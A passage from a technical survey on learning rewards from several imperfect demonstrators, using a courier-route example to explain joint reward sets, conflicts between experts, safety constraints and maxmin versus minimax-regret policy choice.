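The condition depends only on the environments and discount factors, so a designer can check it before recording any demonstrations. If the two environments and discount factors are identical, the two halves of the matrix are equal and the rank is only |S|. This is the duplicate problem again, since the two experts would behave identically. The condition held in all 100 of the paper's trials with randomly generated 18-state environments. Fairly small differences can be enough, since it also held for two 100-cell grids that differed only in how often the agent slipped into a neighbouring cell, and for experts in the same grid with different discount factors.

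If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does, the reward remains ambiguous no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues show this with a grid in which wind blows the agent around. Observing experts under different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert, and further experts didn't help. The recovered reward was still wrong, but an agent trained on it under a new wind distribution learned the optimal policy. The paper proves that, in general, the recovered reward is good enough for a new environment exactly when observing another expert there would not have reduced the ambiguity further.

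Restricting the reward to a few features also helps. In an economic model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

These results don't carry over directly to the intersection method, which gives up this precision to assume less. It uses only an inequality on the expert's total value. Rolland and colleagues require every expert to be optimal under their model, which they acknowledge real people don't follow.

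### When another expert narrows the joint set

Adding an expert can't enlarge the joint set. Kim and colleagues also give the exact condition for it to shrink. A new expert with slack ε′ removes some rewards if and only if

ε′ < the expert's largest shortfall under any reward still in the joint set.

Suppose the first two couriers have narrowed t to the range from 0.375 to 0.625. Route A's largest shortfall in this range is 2, at t = 0.375, so another courier who takes A narrows the range only if their slack is below 2. For example, a slack of 1.5 raises the lower limit to 0.4375. A courier who takes C adds no information, even with zero slack, because C is the best route throughout the range. A perfect expert can therefore be uninformative if imperfect ones have already narrowed the set enough.

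This condition requires a search over the current joint set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler one, which guarantees shrinkage but isn't necessary for it. Let Z be the set of state–action pairs that earlier experts visited, |Z| the number of such pairs, and α the discounted share of time that the new expert spends outside Z. The joint set shrinks if

ε′ < α/|Z|.

One reward in the joint set is 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and 0 elsewhere, since all the earlier experts are optimal under it. The new expert loses α/|Z| by leaving the familiar pairs, so a slack below that amount excludes this reward. The constraint is sensible because it removes the hypothesis that only familiar behaviour is valuable, but the threshold is tiny. In the paper's grid-world test, all 400 cells are possible starting points, so |Z| is at least 400 and the threshold is at most 0.0025, far below the slack of 0.1 used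 there. Kim and colleagues point out that the threshold is small because they make all the rewards sum to one, and that it would change with the scale. The exact condition is more useful in practice.

Poiani and colleagues ask what imperfect experts add when the agent also observes an optimal one. In their simplest example, the experts behave alike except in one state, where the optimal expert takes action 1 and the other takes action 2. Let x and y be the rewards for these two actions, each between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's behaviour implies x ≥ y, which leaves half the unit square of possible rewards. The second expert, with slack ε, adds the condition x − y ≤ ε. This reduces the remaining area from 0.5 to 0.375 when ε = 0.5, and to 0.095 when ε = 0.1.

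The optimal expert's choice shows that action 2 is no better than action 1, and the imperfect expert's choice limits how much worse it can be. Together, these constraints are the near-indifference inequality with one slack set to zero. Suppose expert 1's choice of A is optimal, so that t is at least 0.625. If expert 2 loses at most 4 by taking B, then 16t − 8 is at most 4, so t is at most 0.75. With a slack of 8 instead of 4, expert 2's choice would not narrow the range of t any further.

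For tasks with more states, Poiani and colleagues break the imperfect expert's loss down into individual deviations. Let ζ(s,a) be the loss from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and let d(s) be the discounted number of times that the imperfect expert, whose policy is π, visits s. The constraint is

Σ d(s) π(a|s) ζ(s,a) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the states and the actions that the optimal expert never takes there. The paper requires this from every starting state, which is stricter than bounding the average loss. An imperfect expert therefore provides information only about the states where it departs from the optimal expert, and it provides more if it departs often and loses little overall. A copy of the optimal expert makes the left-hand side zero and rules out nothing.

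This extra information requires extra data. Poiani and colleagues analyse a learner that can query any state and action and observe both the next state and what each expert would do. They ask how many queries it needs to recover the set of consistent rewards to within an error e, with a probability of failure of at most p. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of

|S||A| (|S| + log(1/p)) / (e²(1 − γ)²)

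queries, where |A| is the number of actions. This bound comes from the optimal expert alone, so adding imperfect experts never makes the estimation problem easier in the worst case.

Imperfect experts can make the set of consistent rewards harder to estimate. Let π_min be the smallest non-zero probability with which any imperfect expert takes an action, and let q be the largest slack divided by π_min. When q is below 1, some tasks require on the order of q²|S| log(1/p) / (e² π_min) queries. The difficulty comes from rare actions. If an expert with a slack of 0.005 takes an action 1% of the time, the constraint implies that the action loses at most 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. If the learner estimates the action's frequency at 2%, the limit falls to 0.25, and the learner wrongly excludes some rewards from the set. When q is at most 1, sampling every state and action equally often matches the larger of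 the two bounds, up to constants and logarithms. The analysis doesn't cover a fixed set of recordings, which is what the courier robot has. The paper leaves that case to future work and describes it as likely to be harder, because the learner can't choose which states the recordings cover.

### Recovering the right rewards without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues do not assume that any expert is optimal. They aim to recover the set of rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even though no expert has demonstrated that policy. They measure success by a gap, the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any reward in the joint set. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

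In the courier's town, suppose the true weight is t = 0.5. Route C is optimal for every t from 0.375 to 0.625, which is exactly the joint set that the two couriers leave with a slack of 2, so the gap is zero. The robot has learned which rewards favour C even though neither courier took that route.

Kim and colleagues' theorems assume what they call dataset consistency, which means that the declared slacks don't exclude any reward in a target set. The analyst chooses this set from the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal. If it contains only the true reward, dataset consistency is the same as every slack being valid. A larger set requires more slack. At t = 0.5 each courier falls short by 1, so a slack of 1 is enough to keep the true weight. But at the ends of the range where C is optimal, one courier falls short by 2, so keeping the whole range requires a slack of 2.

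The first recovery bound concerns closeness. Let d* be the optimal policy's discounted share of time in each state–action pair. For any mixture of the experts, let d be the corresponding shares, and let ε be the average of the experts' slacks with the same mixing probabilities. Then

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences between the shares. The bound applies to every mixture, so we can use whichever gives the smallest value. To prove it, note that a mixture's shortfall under any reward is the average of the experts' shortfalls, which is at most ε for rewards in the joint set. Replacing the mixture by the optimal policy changes the value by at most the distance between them, because no single reward exceeds 1.

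This bound can be loose. For the couriers, we can replace the distance with the largest difference in any feature total, because their weights are non-negative and sum to one. An even mixture of A and B has totals (6, 6), and C has totals (7, 7), so this difference is 1. With a slack of 2, the bound is 3, although the true gap is 0. The bound is also never smaller than the smallest individual slack, so it is informative only if at least one expert is known to be nearly optimal.

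The second bound doesn't need such an expert. It requires the experts to cover the ways in which a reward could be wrong. Let r̃ be any reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. The theorem assumes that for every such r̃ there is an expert k, and a reward r′ under which the optimal policy is optimal, such that

- expert k's shortfall under r′ is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, and
- (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0, which means that moving from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's advantage over expert k.

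The gap is then at most δ. Expert k's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three parts: the optimal policy's shortfall, which exceeds δ; the increase in its advantage over the expert, which is positive; and the expert's shortfall under r′, which is at least εₖ − δ. This sum exceeds εₖ, so expert k's constraint excludes r̃.

We can check this with the couriers. At the wrong weight t = 0.7, A is worth 7.6 and C is worth 7. For r′ we use t = 0.625, where C is still optimal and expert 2's route B falls short by 2, exactly expert 2's slack. At t = 0.7, C falls short of A by 0.6, and its advantage over B has grown by 0.6, from 2 to 2.6. Expert 2's shortfall is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.2, which exceeds the slack of 2, so the constraint rules out t = 0.7. The same argument rules out every t above 0.625, and expert 1's constraint rules out every t below 0.375. The assumption holds with δ = 0, although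 neither courier is close to optimal.

The result depends on slacks that are nearly exact. If both couriers had a slack of 3, the joint set would run from 0.3125 to 0.6875. At t = 0.6875, C is 0.5 worse than A, so the gap is 0.5. The theorem would guarantee only a gap of at most 1, because B's shortfall at t = 0.625 is 1 below its slack. A designer who chooses generous slacks to avoid excluding the true reward therefore gets a weaker recovery guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove that if suitable experts exist for all the wrong rewards, then for any δ above zero a finite number of them is enough, but they don't say how many. Both recovery bounds show why intersection can succeed, but they involve the optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know, so the designer can't use them to check in advance whether a particular group of experts is good enough.

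Even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good policy. Routes A and C tie at t = 0.625, so an agent that selected this weight from the joint set could take A. Under the true weight of t = 0.5, A is worth 6 and C is worth 7. A weight strictly between 0.375 and 0.625 avoids the tie. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that a reward in the interior of the set of rewards that make the optimal policy optimal has no unrelated policies tied for best.

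## When no reward satisfies every expert

The joint set can be empty. Suppose the designer assumes the two couriers are closer to optimal and allows each a slack of only 0.5. Route C is always worth 7, so A must be worth at least 6.5, which makes expert 1 consistent only with t ≥ 0.5625. By the same arithmetic, expert 2 is consistent only with t ≤ 0.4375. No weight t satisfies both conditions, so the robot has no reward to plan for.

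Huang and colleagues give no procedure for when no reward satisfies every expert. Under both their definition and Kim and colleagues' definition, some uninformative rewards are always consistent with every expert, so the joint set is never empty. A contradiction between experts can make the set empty only if a normalisation excludes those rewards, as it does when the courier's two weights must sum to one.

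If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and all the experts work in the same environment, there is an exact test for emptiness. The joint set is empty if and only if some policy beats some mixture of the experts, on every feature, by more than the mixture's average slack. One direction is easy to prove:

1. If a policy is ahead of the mixture by more than the average slack on every feature, it is ahead by more than that amount under any permitted weights.
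2. If every expert were within its slack under some weights, the mixture would be within the average slack under those weights, which contradicts step 1.

The other direction follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. For the couriers, the mixture is a fair coin flip between A and B, with totals (6, 6). Route C has totals (7, 7), which is 1 higher on both features, so the joint set is empty for any common slack below 1. The test also identifies the policy that makes the joint set empty, which helps us find the reason.

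A single expert can fail this test too. If one courier takes A on half of all days and B on the other half, that courier's totals are (6, 6), and no t is consistent with a slack of 0.5. *Inverse Optimization* proves a similar result for linear programs. If a solution is in the interior of the feasible region, even very close to the boundary, the exact inverse problem is unsolvable. So the designer should check each expert alone before blaming the failure on disagreement between experts.

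### How much slack is missing

A natural repair is to add as little slack as possible. Give each expert i an extra allowance δᵢ, and solve

minimise δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

subject to w·μᵢ ≥ w·μ − εᵢ − δᵢ for every expert i and every achievable μ, with δᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights normalised as before.

For a given μ, the constraints and the objective are jointly linear in w and δᵢ, so the problem is convex and any locally best solution is also globally best. The linear program from Kim and colleagues needs just one more variable per expert. To minimise the largest allowance instead of the total, we add a variable m, require δᵢ ≤ m for every expert, and minimise m. The problem is still a linear program. The relative form of slack is less convenient because δᵢ then multiplies the weights, but the problem is convex once δ is fixed, so a designer can still try one common value of δ at a time.

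For the couriers, when t is from 0.4375 to 0.5625, expert 1 needs an allowance of 4.5 − 8t and expert 2 needs 8t − 3.5. The total is 1 throughout this range and higher outside it, so every t in the range minimises the total. Only t = 0.5 minimises the largest allowance, and there each expert needs 0.5.

The two criteria differ more when there are more experts. If another courier takes A with a slack of 0.5, the total becomes 2(4.5 − 8t) + (8t − 3.5) = 5.5 − 8t in the same range. It is lowest at t = 0.5625, where expert 2 receives the whole allowance of 1. Minimising the total therefore lets the number of experts on each side affect the result, which intersection avoids. Minimising the largest allowance still gives t = 0.5. If every declared slack is zero, the total depends only on the average of the experts' feature totals, because the experts' shortfalls sum to the number of experts times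 the shortfall of that average. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* finds a similar reduction in inverse linear optimisation, where a set of observed decisions that all violate the model's constraints can be replaced by a single point.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm for large problems resembles this repair. It replaces the hard constraints with penalties, such as the square of the amount by which an expert exceeds its slack. With squared penalties alone, the couriers would again get t = 0.5. But the algorithm also rewards a large gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy, so it may accept some violations even when the joint set isn't empty. A small violation in its output therefore doesn't prove that the experts conflict.

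The smallest repair shouldn't be the last step, because it assumes that the experts are as good as the recordings permit and leaves no margin. Adding 0.5 to each courier's slack makes the joint set the single point t = 0.5. If the true weight is 0.45, expert 1 falls short by 1.4, and the repaired set excludes it. The repair is more useful as a measure of how far the experts must fall short. Whatever weight the couriers share, their slacks must sum to at least 2, so at least one of them loses 1 or more, and the designer can judge whether that is believable.

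### Finding the cause

If it is believable, the original slack was probably too low, and the designer should raise it by more than the minimum. The couriers may have overlooked route C, which we can test by showing them the route. Couriers who share a weight near 0.5 should switch to C once they know about it.

Estimation error is the easiest cause to check, because the designer can calculate how much of the gap it could explain. If the recordings give each feature total to within 0.25, a slack of 0.75 allows for the error. The couriers' sets still don't intersect at that slack, so estimation error alone can't explain the conflict, at the chosen level of confidence. An error of 0.5 could explain it, and by Hoeffding's inequality, ruling out errors that large takes about 1,000 recordings of each courier. If the conflict comes from estimation error, the missing slack should shrink towards zero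 as the designer collects more recordings.

More recordings won't help if the reward lacks a feature the experts care about. Suppose route C climbs a steep hill, and we add flatness as a third feature, which totals 8 on each of A and B and 0 on C. With weights of 0.4 on time, 0.4 on quiet and 0.2 on flatness, A and B are each worth 6.4 and C is worth 5.6, so both couriers are optimal without any slack. Adding slack instead of the missing feature would be a mistake, because it would send the robot over the hill that both couriers avoided.

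From the emptiness test, the designer learns to ask why nobody takes C. If both couriers mention the hill, a feature is missing. If expert 1 says C is too slow and expert 2 says it is too noisy, their goals probably differ.

Software can also check for faulty features. *ELEMENTAL* (2024), a system that uses a vision-language model to write reward features for robots, compares the feature totals of the learned policy with those of the demonstration. If a feature's totals stay far apart, *ELEMENTAL* prompts the model to treat the feature as impossible to match as written, and to consider changing its scale, checking its code for errors or discarding it. In the courier example, a robot that takes C collects 7 of each feature, while the couriers average 6. Because these are all the features the designer measured, the gap suggests that the couriers are either making mistakes or getting something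 the designer didn't measure.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses variation between demonstrations to find features that they leave underspecified. The totals of these features should vary widely, while those of features that people consistently optimise should vary little. The robot describes the features it is unsure about in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated table-top task and a study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did. With several experts, wide variation can also come from disagreement. Time saved ranges from 2 to 10 across our two couriers, even if each optimises perfectly for their own weight. Comparing the variation within each expert's recordings with the variation between experts helps to separate disagreement from underspecification. The method also works only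 on features that the robot already has, so it can't discover a missing one such as the hill.

Adding features can hide a conflict without resolving it. For example, a feature that records whether a route was ever demonstrated would make both couriers optimal, but it wouldn't help the robot evaluate a new route. A proposed feature should therefore also predict choices that the designer didn't use to find it.

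### Leaving an expert out

Sometimes a single expert is responsible for the conflict. One way to check is to remove each expert in turn and see whether the remaining sets intersect. With only two couriers, this can't identify which one is responsible, because removing either leaves a nonempty set. Suppose there are two more couriers, one who takes A and one who takes C, and all four have a slack of 0.5. The courier who takes C allows t from 0.3125 to 0.6875. Removing expert 2 leaves a joint set from 0.5625 to 0.6875, while removing anyone else leaves it empty.

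When there are many experts, Helly's theorem, a result from geometry, narrows the search for the conflict. If there are k features, the weights sum to one, and no reward satisfies every expert, then there is a group of at most k experts whom no reward satisfies together. The courier's town has two features, so any conflict there can be traced to two particular couriers, however many there are. With five features, the designer can see a contradiction by looking at no more than five experts, although there may be several such groups.

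Expert 2 is outnumbered but may still be right. The two couriers who take A may have learned the same bad habit from the same trainer. Deciding whom to drop requires evidence from outside the recordings, such as delivery complaints or a known fault in the recorder.

*Quantile Inverse Optimization* (2019) formalises leaving some observations out. The designer chooses a share, and the method looks for objectives under which at least that share of the observed decisions are near-optimal. Applied to rewards, this protects the agent from a few bad experts without the designer having to identify them in advance. However, the set of permitted rewards may no longer be convex. If we require only one of the original two couriers to be within a slack of 0.5, the permitted weights are those up to 0.4375 and those from 0.5625, and the weights in between are excluded.

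Whether down-weighting an expert is gentler than excluding them depends on how we do it. If we minimise a weighted sum of the allowances and trust expert 1 just 1% more than expert 2, the solution jumps to t = 0.5625 and expert 2 gets the whole allowance. Squaring the allowances before adding them avoids the jump. Either way, we need some basis for deciding how much to trust each expert. Pan and colleagues can learn this from the demonstrations because their model has a single best policy, and demonstrators differ only in how often they depart from it. If the experts want different things, one may get a low expertise score just for having an unusual goal.

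Much of the recent work on choosing demonstrations comes from robotics. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on selecting simulated demonstrations for robots, divides existing methods into those that score properties of the demonstrations, including whether demonstrators are compatible with each other, and those that measure how useful the data are to a policy. Scores of the first kind can mislead. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether such scores find demonstrations that harm a policy or only unusual-looking ones, and concludes that scores based on actions alone miss harmful structural defects. *CUPID* (2025) found that selecting by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than selecting at random. It instead runs the trained policy to estimate how each demonstration affected the policy's performance.

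Even a competent expert can be a bad model for a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The spoon may slip when the robot tries the same grip, so the robot's own attempts reveal the problem. But all of these performance-based methods need a measure of success. For the couriers, a measure that rewards speed would keep expert 1's recordings, and one that rewards quiet would keep expert 2's. We couldn't learn from either measure whether the two experts share a goal.

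### Goals that differ

To find out whether goals differ, the designer can give each expert more choices. If each courier's choices fit a narrow range of t across many towns, and the couriers' ranges don't overlap, different goals are a better explanation than random mistakes, because mistakes such as overlooking a route would not produce such a stable pattern.

With many demonstrations, an algorithm can look for the groups itself. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews methods that cluster demonstrations by the reward that seems to explain them. One family alternates between assigning demonstrations to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward. Another uses a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. Most of these methods handle only discrete states, according to the paper.

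*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested what happens in simulated robot tasks when the assumed number of goals is too low or too high. Existing methods clustered demonstrations less well when the number was wrong or the behaviours overlapped, which made the learned rewards worse. The paper's own method first maps the demonstrations into a space where different behaviours lie further apart, and it did better at both clustering and reward learning. But different clusters of behaviour don't necessarily reflect different goals. Couriers who share t = 0.5 but err in opposite directions would also form two clusters.

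One person's goals can also change. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assigns each step of a demonstration to one of several reward functions, based on the context and what came before. A courier who hurries in the morning and keeps quiet at night could act optimally at every moment and still have average totals of (6, 6), which no single t explains with a slack of 0.5. Splitting the courier's recordings by time of day would resolve the contradiction.

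A non-empty joint set doesn't prove that the experts share a goal, as the example of the couriers with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 showed. If expert 1 has t = 0.8 and expert 2 has t = 0.2, a slack of 2 again leaves the range 0.375 to 0.625. Neither expert's weight is in that range, so the method's guarantee covers neither of them. The robot could plan for t = 0.625, where A and C tie, and take A. Expert 2 would then get 3.6 instead of 8.4, and the robot couldn't detect the problem from the calculation.

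The generous slack that seemed prudent for a single expert has a drawback here. It is more likely to keep the true reward if there is one, but also more likely to hide the fact that there isn't. It therefore helps to compute the smallest slack at which the sets intersect, even if they already intersect at the declared slack. If the couriers need a slack of 1 each and the designer expected them to need only 0.2, the disagreement deserves attention.

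### Protecting each expert's own reward

If the experts want different things, the agent can try to do acceptably well by each of them. It then considers the worst case over every reward that at least one expert might have (the union of the experts' sets), rather than only the rewards that all of them permit (the intersection).

For linear rewards, the worst case over a union equals the worst case over its convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the rewards in the union. To prove this, take any average w = λ₁w₁ + … + λₙwₙ of rewards in the union, where the λs are non-negative and sum to one. For a policy with feature totals μ,

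w·μ = λ₁(w₁·μ) + … + λₙ(wₙ·μ) ≥ the smallest of the wᵢ·μ.

No average is worse for the policy than the worst reward in the union. The hull contains the union, so its worst case can't be better, and the two worst cases are equal. Protecting two experts therefore also protects every compromise between them, without lowering the worst-case guarantee.

With point estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 for the couriers' weights, the hull runs from 0.2 to 0.8:

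| Policy | Value at t = 0.2 | Value at t = 0.8 | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 8.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Intersection with a slack of 2 also selects C, since C is always worth 7 while A and B can drop to 5. But the two approaches can select different routes. A new route with totals (9, 6) would be worth at least 7.125 throughout the intersection, where t runs from 0.375 to 0.625, so it would beat C under that approach. For expert 2, with t = 0.2, the new route would be worth 6.6, so a robot protecting both couriers would still choose C.

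Each additional expert can only shrink the intersection of the reward sets, so an agent that uses the intersection grows more confident as experts join, perhaps wrongly. An agent that uses the union grows more cautious, because each expert can only enlarge the set of rewards it must consider. A large and varied enough group of experts may leave it no policy with a useful guarantee, and one expert whose reward we have estimated badly is enough to lower the guarantee for everyone.

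A union also requires us to compare rewards between people. Doubling expert 2's weights doubles the reward expert 2 assigns to every route without changing which routes expert 2 prefers. The worst case then depends mostly on expert 1's reward, and the best guarantee comes from taking A about 85% of the time and C otherwise. Requiring each expert's weights to sum to one settles the comparison, but this is a decision about fairness as much as about units. When experts have different goals, we can also train one policy per expert or apply a rule from social choice theory.

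### Combining reward estimates that conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers an agent that has two reward functions from different sources and knows that at least one source may be wrong. In the paper's example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation.

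The standard statistical approach multiplies the probabilities that each source gives to a reward. If the sources conflict, every reward is very improbable according to at least one of them. The product is tiny everywhere, and rescaling it to sum to one can make an arbitrary reward look likely. This is the probabilistic counterpart of an empty intersection, but it is easier to miss because the calculation still returns an answer. The paper instead looks for a broader distribution over rewards, for an agent that can learn more later and should avoid closing off options before then. It sets out four desiderata:

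- If each source may have some feature weights wrong, the distribution should include every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. An assistant booking a flight, with one source favouring the cheapest and the other the fastest, should keep the flights in between as possibilities and ask.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. In a strong version, this applies to each feature separately.
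- The behaviours that the two sources recommend should appear about equally often.

The first and third desiderata conflict, because a distribution that allows for more errors gives less guidance on what to do. The paper's own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates an agent that follows the first reward on a random fraction of runs and the second on the rest. It then fits a single reward to the combined runs, and repeats the process to build a distribution. Optimising any reward in that distribution, under the same model of slightly random choice, gives feature totals that are a mixture of the two sources' totals. The true value of the resulting behaviour is therefore never below that of the worse source. A variant, MIRD-IF, first forms every combination of the two sources' feature weights, then simulates agents following all of them.

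Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. Flour can be made into pasta or dough, dough can be made into cake or toast, and no step can be reversed. One source gives cake a reward of 3, the other gives toast 3, and both give pasta 1. MIRD made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. MIRD-IF kept the flour, in case both high rewards were mistakes and pasta was best. Adding the two rewards made the agent commit to cake or toast immediately. The better choice between dough and flour depends on how far we trust the sources, and the paper counts each as correct under a different desideratum.

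When both sources favoured cake, an agent using a normal distribution centred on their average reward still didn't bake one. The average reward for cake was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22% chance that its reward is negative. When one source's reward was much larger than the other's, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the larger reward dominate the agent's behaviour, though the agent sometimes did nothing. These results come from one toy environment with five random seeds, and the paper didn't test the agent's ability to learn more by asking.

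In the courier's town, MIRD can fit a reward that penalizes features both sources value. Suppose the two sources have weights 0.8 and 0.2, and each simulated courier chooses routes with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's value. In an even mix of their runs, A and B each appear about 40% of the time and C about 20%, so the fitted reward must value C below A and B. Because C has the highest total of time saved and quiet, the fit gives each feature a weight of about −0.36. An agent that reproduces this mix averages 6.2 by either courier's weights, while C gives 7. Averaging the two weights instead gives t = 0.5, which makes C the best route.

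Averaging has the opposite weakness. Suppose A and B both avoid a school that C passes, and neither source's reward mentions the school. Averaging the weights sends the robot past the school. MIRD would make the robot avoid it as often as the simulated couriers did, because their behaviour agrees on that feature. Which result is better depends on whether avoiding the school was a coincidence or a rule.

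### Experts who share only their limits

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume that each expert has a different, unknown reward but that all of them respect the same unknown safety constraints. For example, drivers going to different places all keep their distance and stay in lane. Each constraint limits a cost that is linear in the features: c·μ ≤ ξ, where c holds the cost weights and ξ is the limit.

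If every expert satisfies a constraint, every mixture of them does too, because the mixture's cost is a weighted average of the experts' costs. Any policy whose feature totals lie in the convex hull of the experts' totals is therefore safe, even though we know neither the cost function c nor its limit ξ. The agent can then optimise a new reward within the hull. The experts must be safe, but they needn't be good at pursuing their own rewards.

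The paper also proves that no larger set would be safe in every case. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints under which all the experts behave optimally but that policy breaks a rule. The couriers' hull is the line from (10, 2) to (2, 10), and C's totals of (7, 7) lie outside it. If a rule limited the sum of the two totals to 12, A would be the best permitted route at t = 0.8 and B at t = 0.2, but C would be forbidden. The robot therefore can't infer from the recordings that C is allowed, even though they led it to choose C as a fair compromise.

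Lindner and colleagues tested their algorithm, CoCoRL, in 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could enter certain cells. It always returned safe policies, while none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning did, including one that averaged the experts' inferred rewards. In a second test, at a simulated four-way intersection, the agent had to drive straight after learning constraints from drivers who turned left or right. The policies it found within the hull were safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. The inverse reinforcement learning policies mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. When CoCoRL's optimiser found no policy within the hull, the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

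More experts help here by widening the hull, provided that their behaviour varies, but the guarantee requires every expert to be safe. If one driver tailgates, the hull extends towards tailgating, and the agent will treat that driver's behaviour, and any mixture of it with the other experts' behaviour, as permitted.

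## Choosing a policy when many rewards remain

After narrowing the possible rewards to the joint set, the agent must still choose one policy. Sometimes this is easy because one policy is best under every remaining reward. With a slack of 2, the two couriers' demonstrations are consistent with every t from 0.375 to 0.625. Route C is best at all of these weights, so the robot can take it without knowing t more precisely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* similarly compares data sources by whether the ambiguity they leave affects the task.

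Suppose instead that the robot has recordings of expert 1 only, again with a slack of 2. Then t can be anything from 0.375 to 1. Route C is best up to 0.625 and A is best above that. Taking A could lose 2 and taking C could lose 3, and the recordings don't settle which risk is better. The answer depends on what we want to protect:

| Policy | Worst value | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
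| A | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| A with probability 0.6, otherwise C | 5.8 | 1.2 | 7.3 |

Regret under a given reward is the value lost by not following the best policy for that reward. The averages treat every t from 0.375 to 1 as equally likely. C has the highest worst-case value, the mixture has the lowest maximum regret, and A has the highest average value, so three reasonable rules lead to different choices.

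### Maxmin

Huang and colleagues use the maxmin rule, which picks the policy whose value under the worst reward in the joint set is as high as possible:

maximise over μ: the minimum of w·μ over all w in the joint set.

If the true reward is in the joint set, the policy's true value can't be lower than this minimum. This holds regardless of which rewards are more likely. With both couriers, C guarantees 7, while A and B guarantee only 5.

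The maxmin policy need not resemble anything an expert did. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has a top route and a bottom route. The expert takes the top route, which scores 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route scores 90 under both. With a slack of 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert, who falls only 20 short under the second. The version of apprenticeship learning they compare with looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under each reward. It returns the top route because the bottom route scores 10 less under the first reward. Maxmin returns the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

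Huang and colleagues present this as a strength, which is easy to accept with a slack of 25, but the case is weaker when the slack is small. With a slack of 1, the top route is worth at least 89 under every mixture of the two rewards that remains consistent, and it can be worth 100. Maxmin still chooses the bottom route, giving up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The maxmin policy can therefore be worse than the expert under the true reward, even when the expert is nearly optimal.

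The minimax theorem explains this behaviour. Each reward in the set has a best achievable value, and the lowest of these equals the highest value that any policy can guarantee across the set. The maxmin policy is therefore optimal for the least promising reward that remains. When the robot knows only expert 1, the best achievable value is 7 for every t up to 0.625 and then climbs to 10 at t = 1. Maxmin selects C, which is best where that value is lowest.

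Maxmin can also fail to favor a policy that is never worse than another and sometimes better. If expert 1 is flawless, t is at least 0.625. Route A is then never worse than C and is up to 3 better. But both have a worst value of 7, at t = 0.625, so maxmin ranks them equally. A designer who uses maxmin should add a way to break ties, such as the average value.

### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compare policies by what they lose instead of what they earn. Their definition has three stages:

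1. The regret of μ under w is the maximum of w·μ′ − w·μ over all achievable μ′.
2. The largest regret of μ is its maximum regret over all w in the set.
3. The minimax regret policy has the smallest largest regret.

Suppose policy X scores 10 under one reward and 1 under another, while policy Y scores 2 under both. Maxmin picks Y because its worst score is 2, while X's is 1. Minimax regret picks X because choosing X over Y loses at most 1 point, while choosing Y over X could lose 8. If the agent can mix policies, minimax regret picks X with probability 8/9 and Y with probability 1/9. The expected regret is then 8/9 under either reward (8 × 1/9 under the first and 1 × 8/9 under the second).

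Whichever reward in the set is the true one, no policy beats the minimax regret policy by more than the latter's largest regret. This fits well with the intersection method because an expert's slack already limits regret. In the expert's environment, copying an expert with slack ε has a regret of at most ε under every reward in the joint set. The minimax regret policy's largest regret is no higher, so it loses at most the smallest slack that the designer declared. Maxmin has no such limit, and in the grid example with a slack of 1, its regret was as high as 10. Minimax regret keeps to the top route at least 10/11 of the time in that example and loses less than 1. The limit on its regret no longer applies in a new environment, where copying the expert may be impossible.

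Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the idea by intersecting the sets of rewards allowed by demonstrations and comparisons, then choosing the output with the smallest worst-case loss. For an agent that must plan, the loss is regret. They also use the remaining worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for the task. In the courier example, this loss is 1.2 when the robot has seen only expert 1 and 0 when it has seen both experts. If the loss is too high, the designer has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

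Maxmin compares values across rewards, so its choice can depend on where each reward's zero point is. Suppose we add 10 to every score under the second reward, so that X scores 11 and Y scores 12. Y still scores 1 higher than X under that reward, but maxmin now picks X. Regrets don't change, because the constant cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's.

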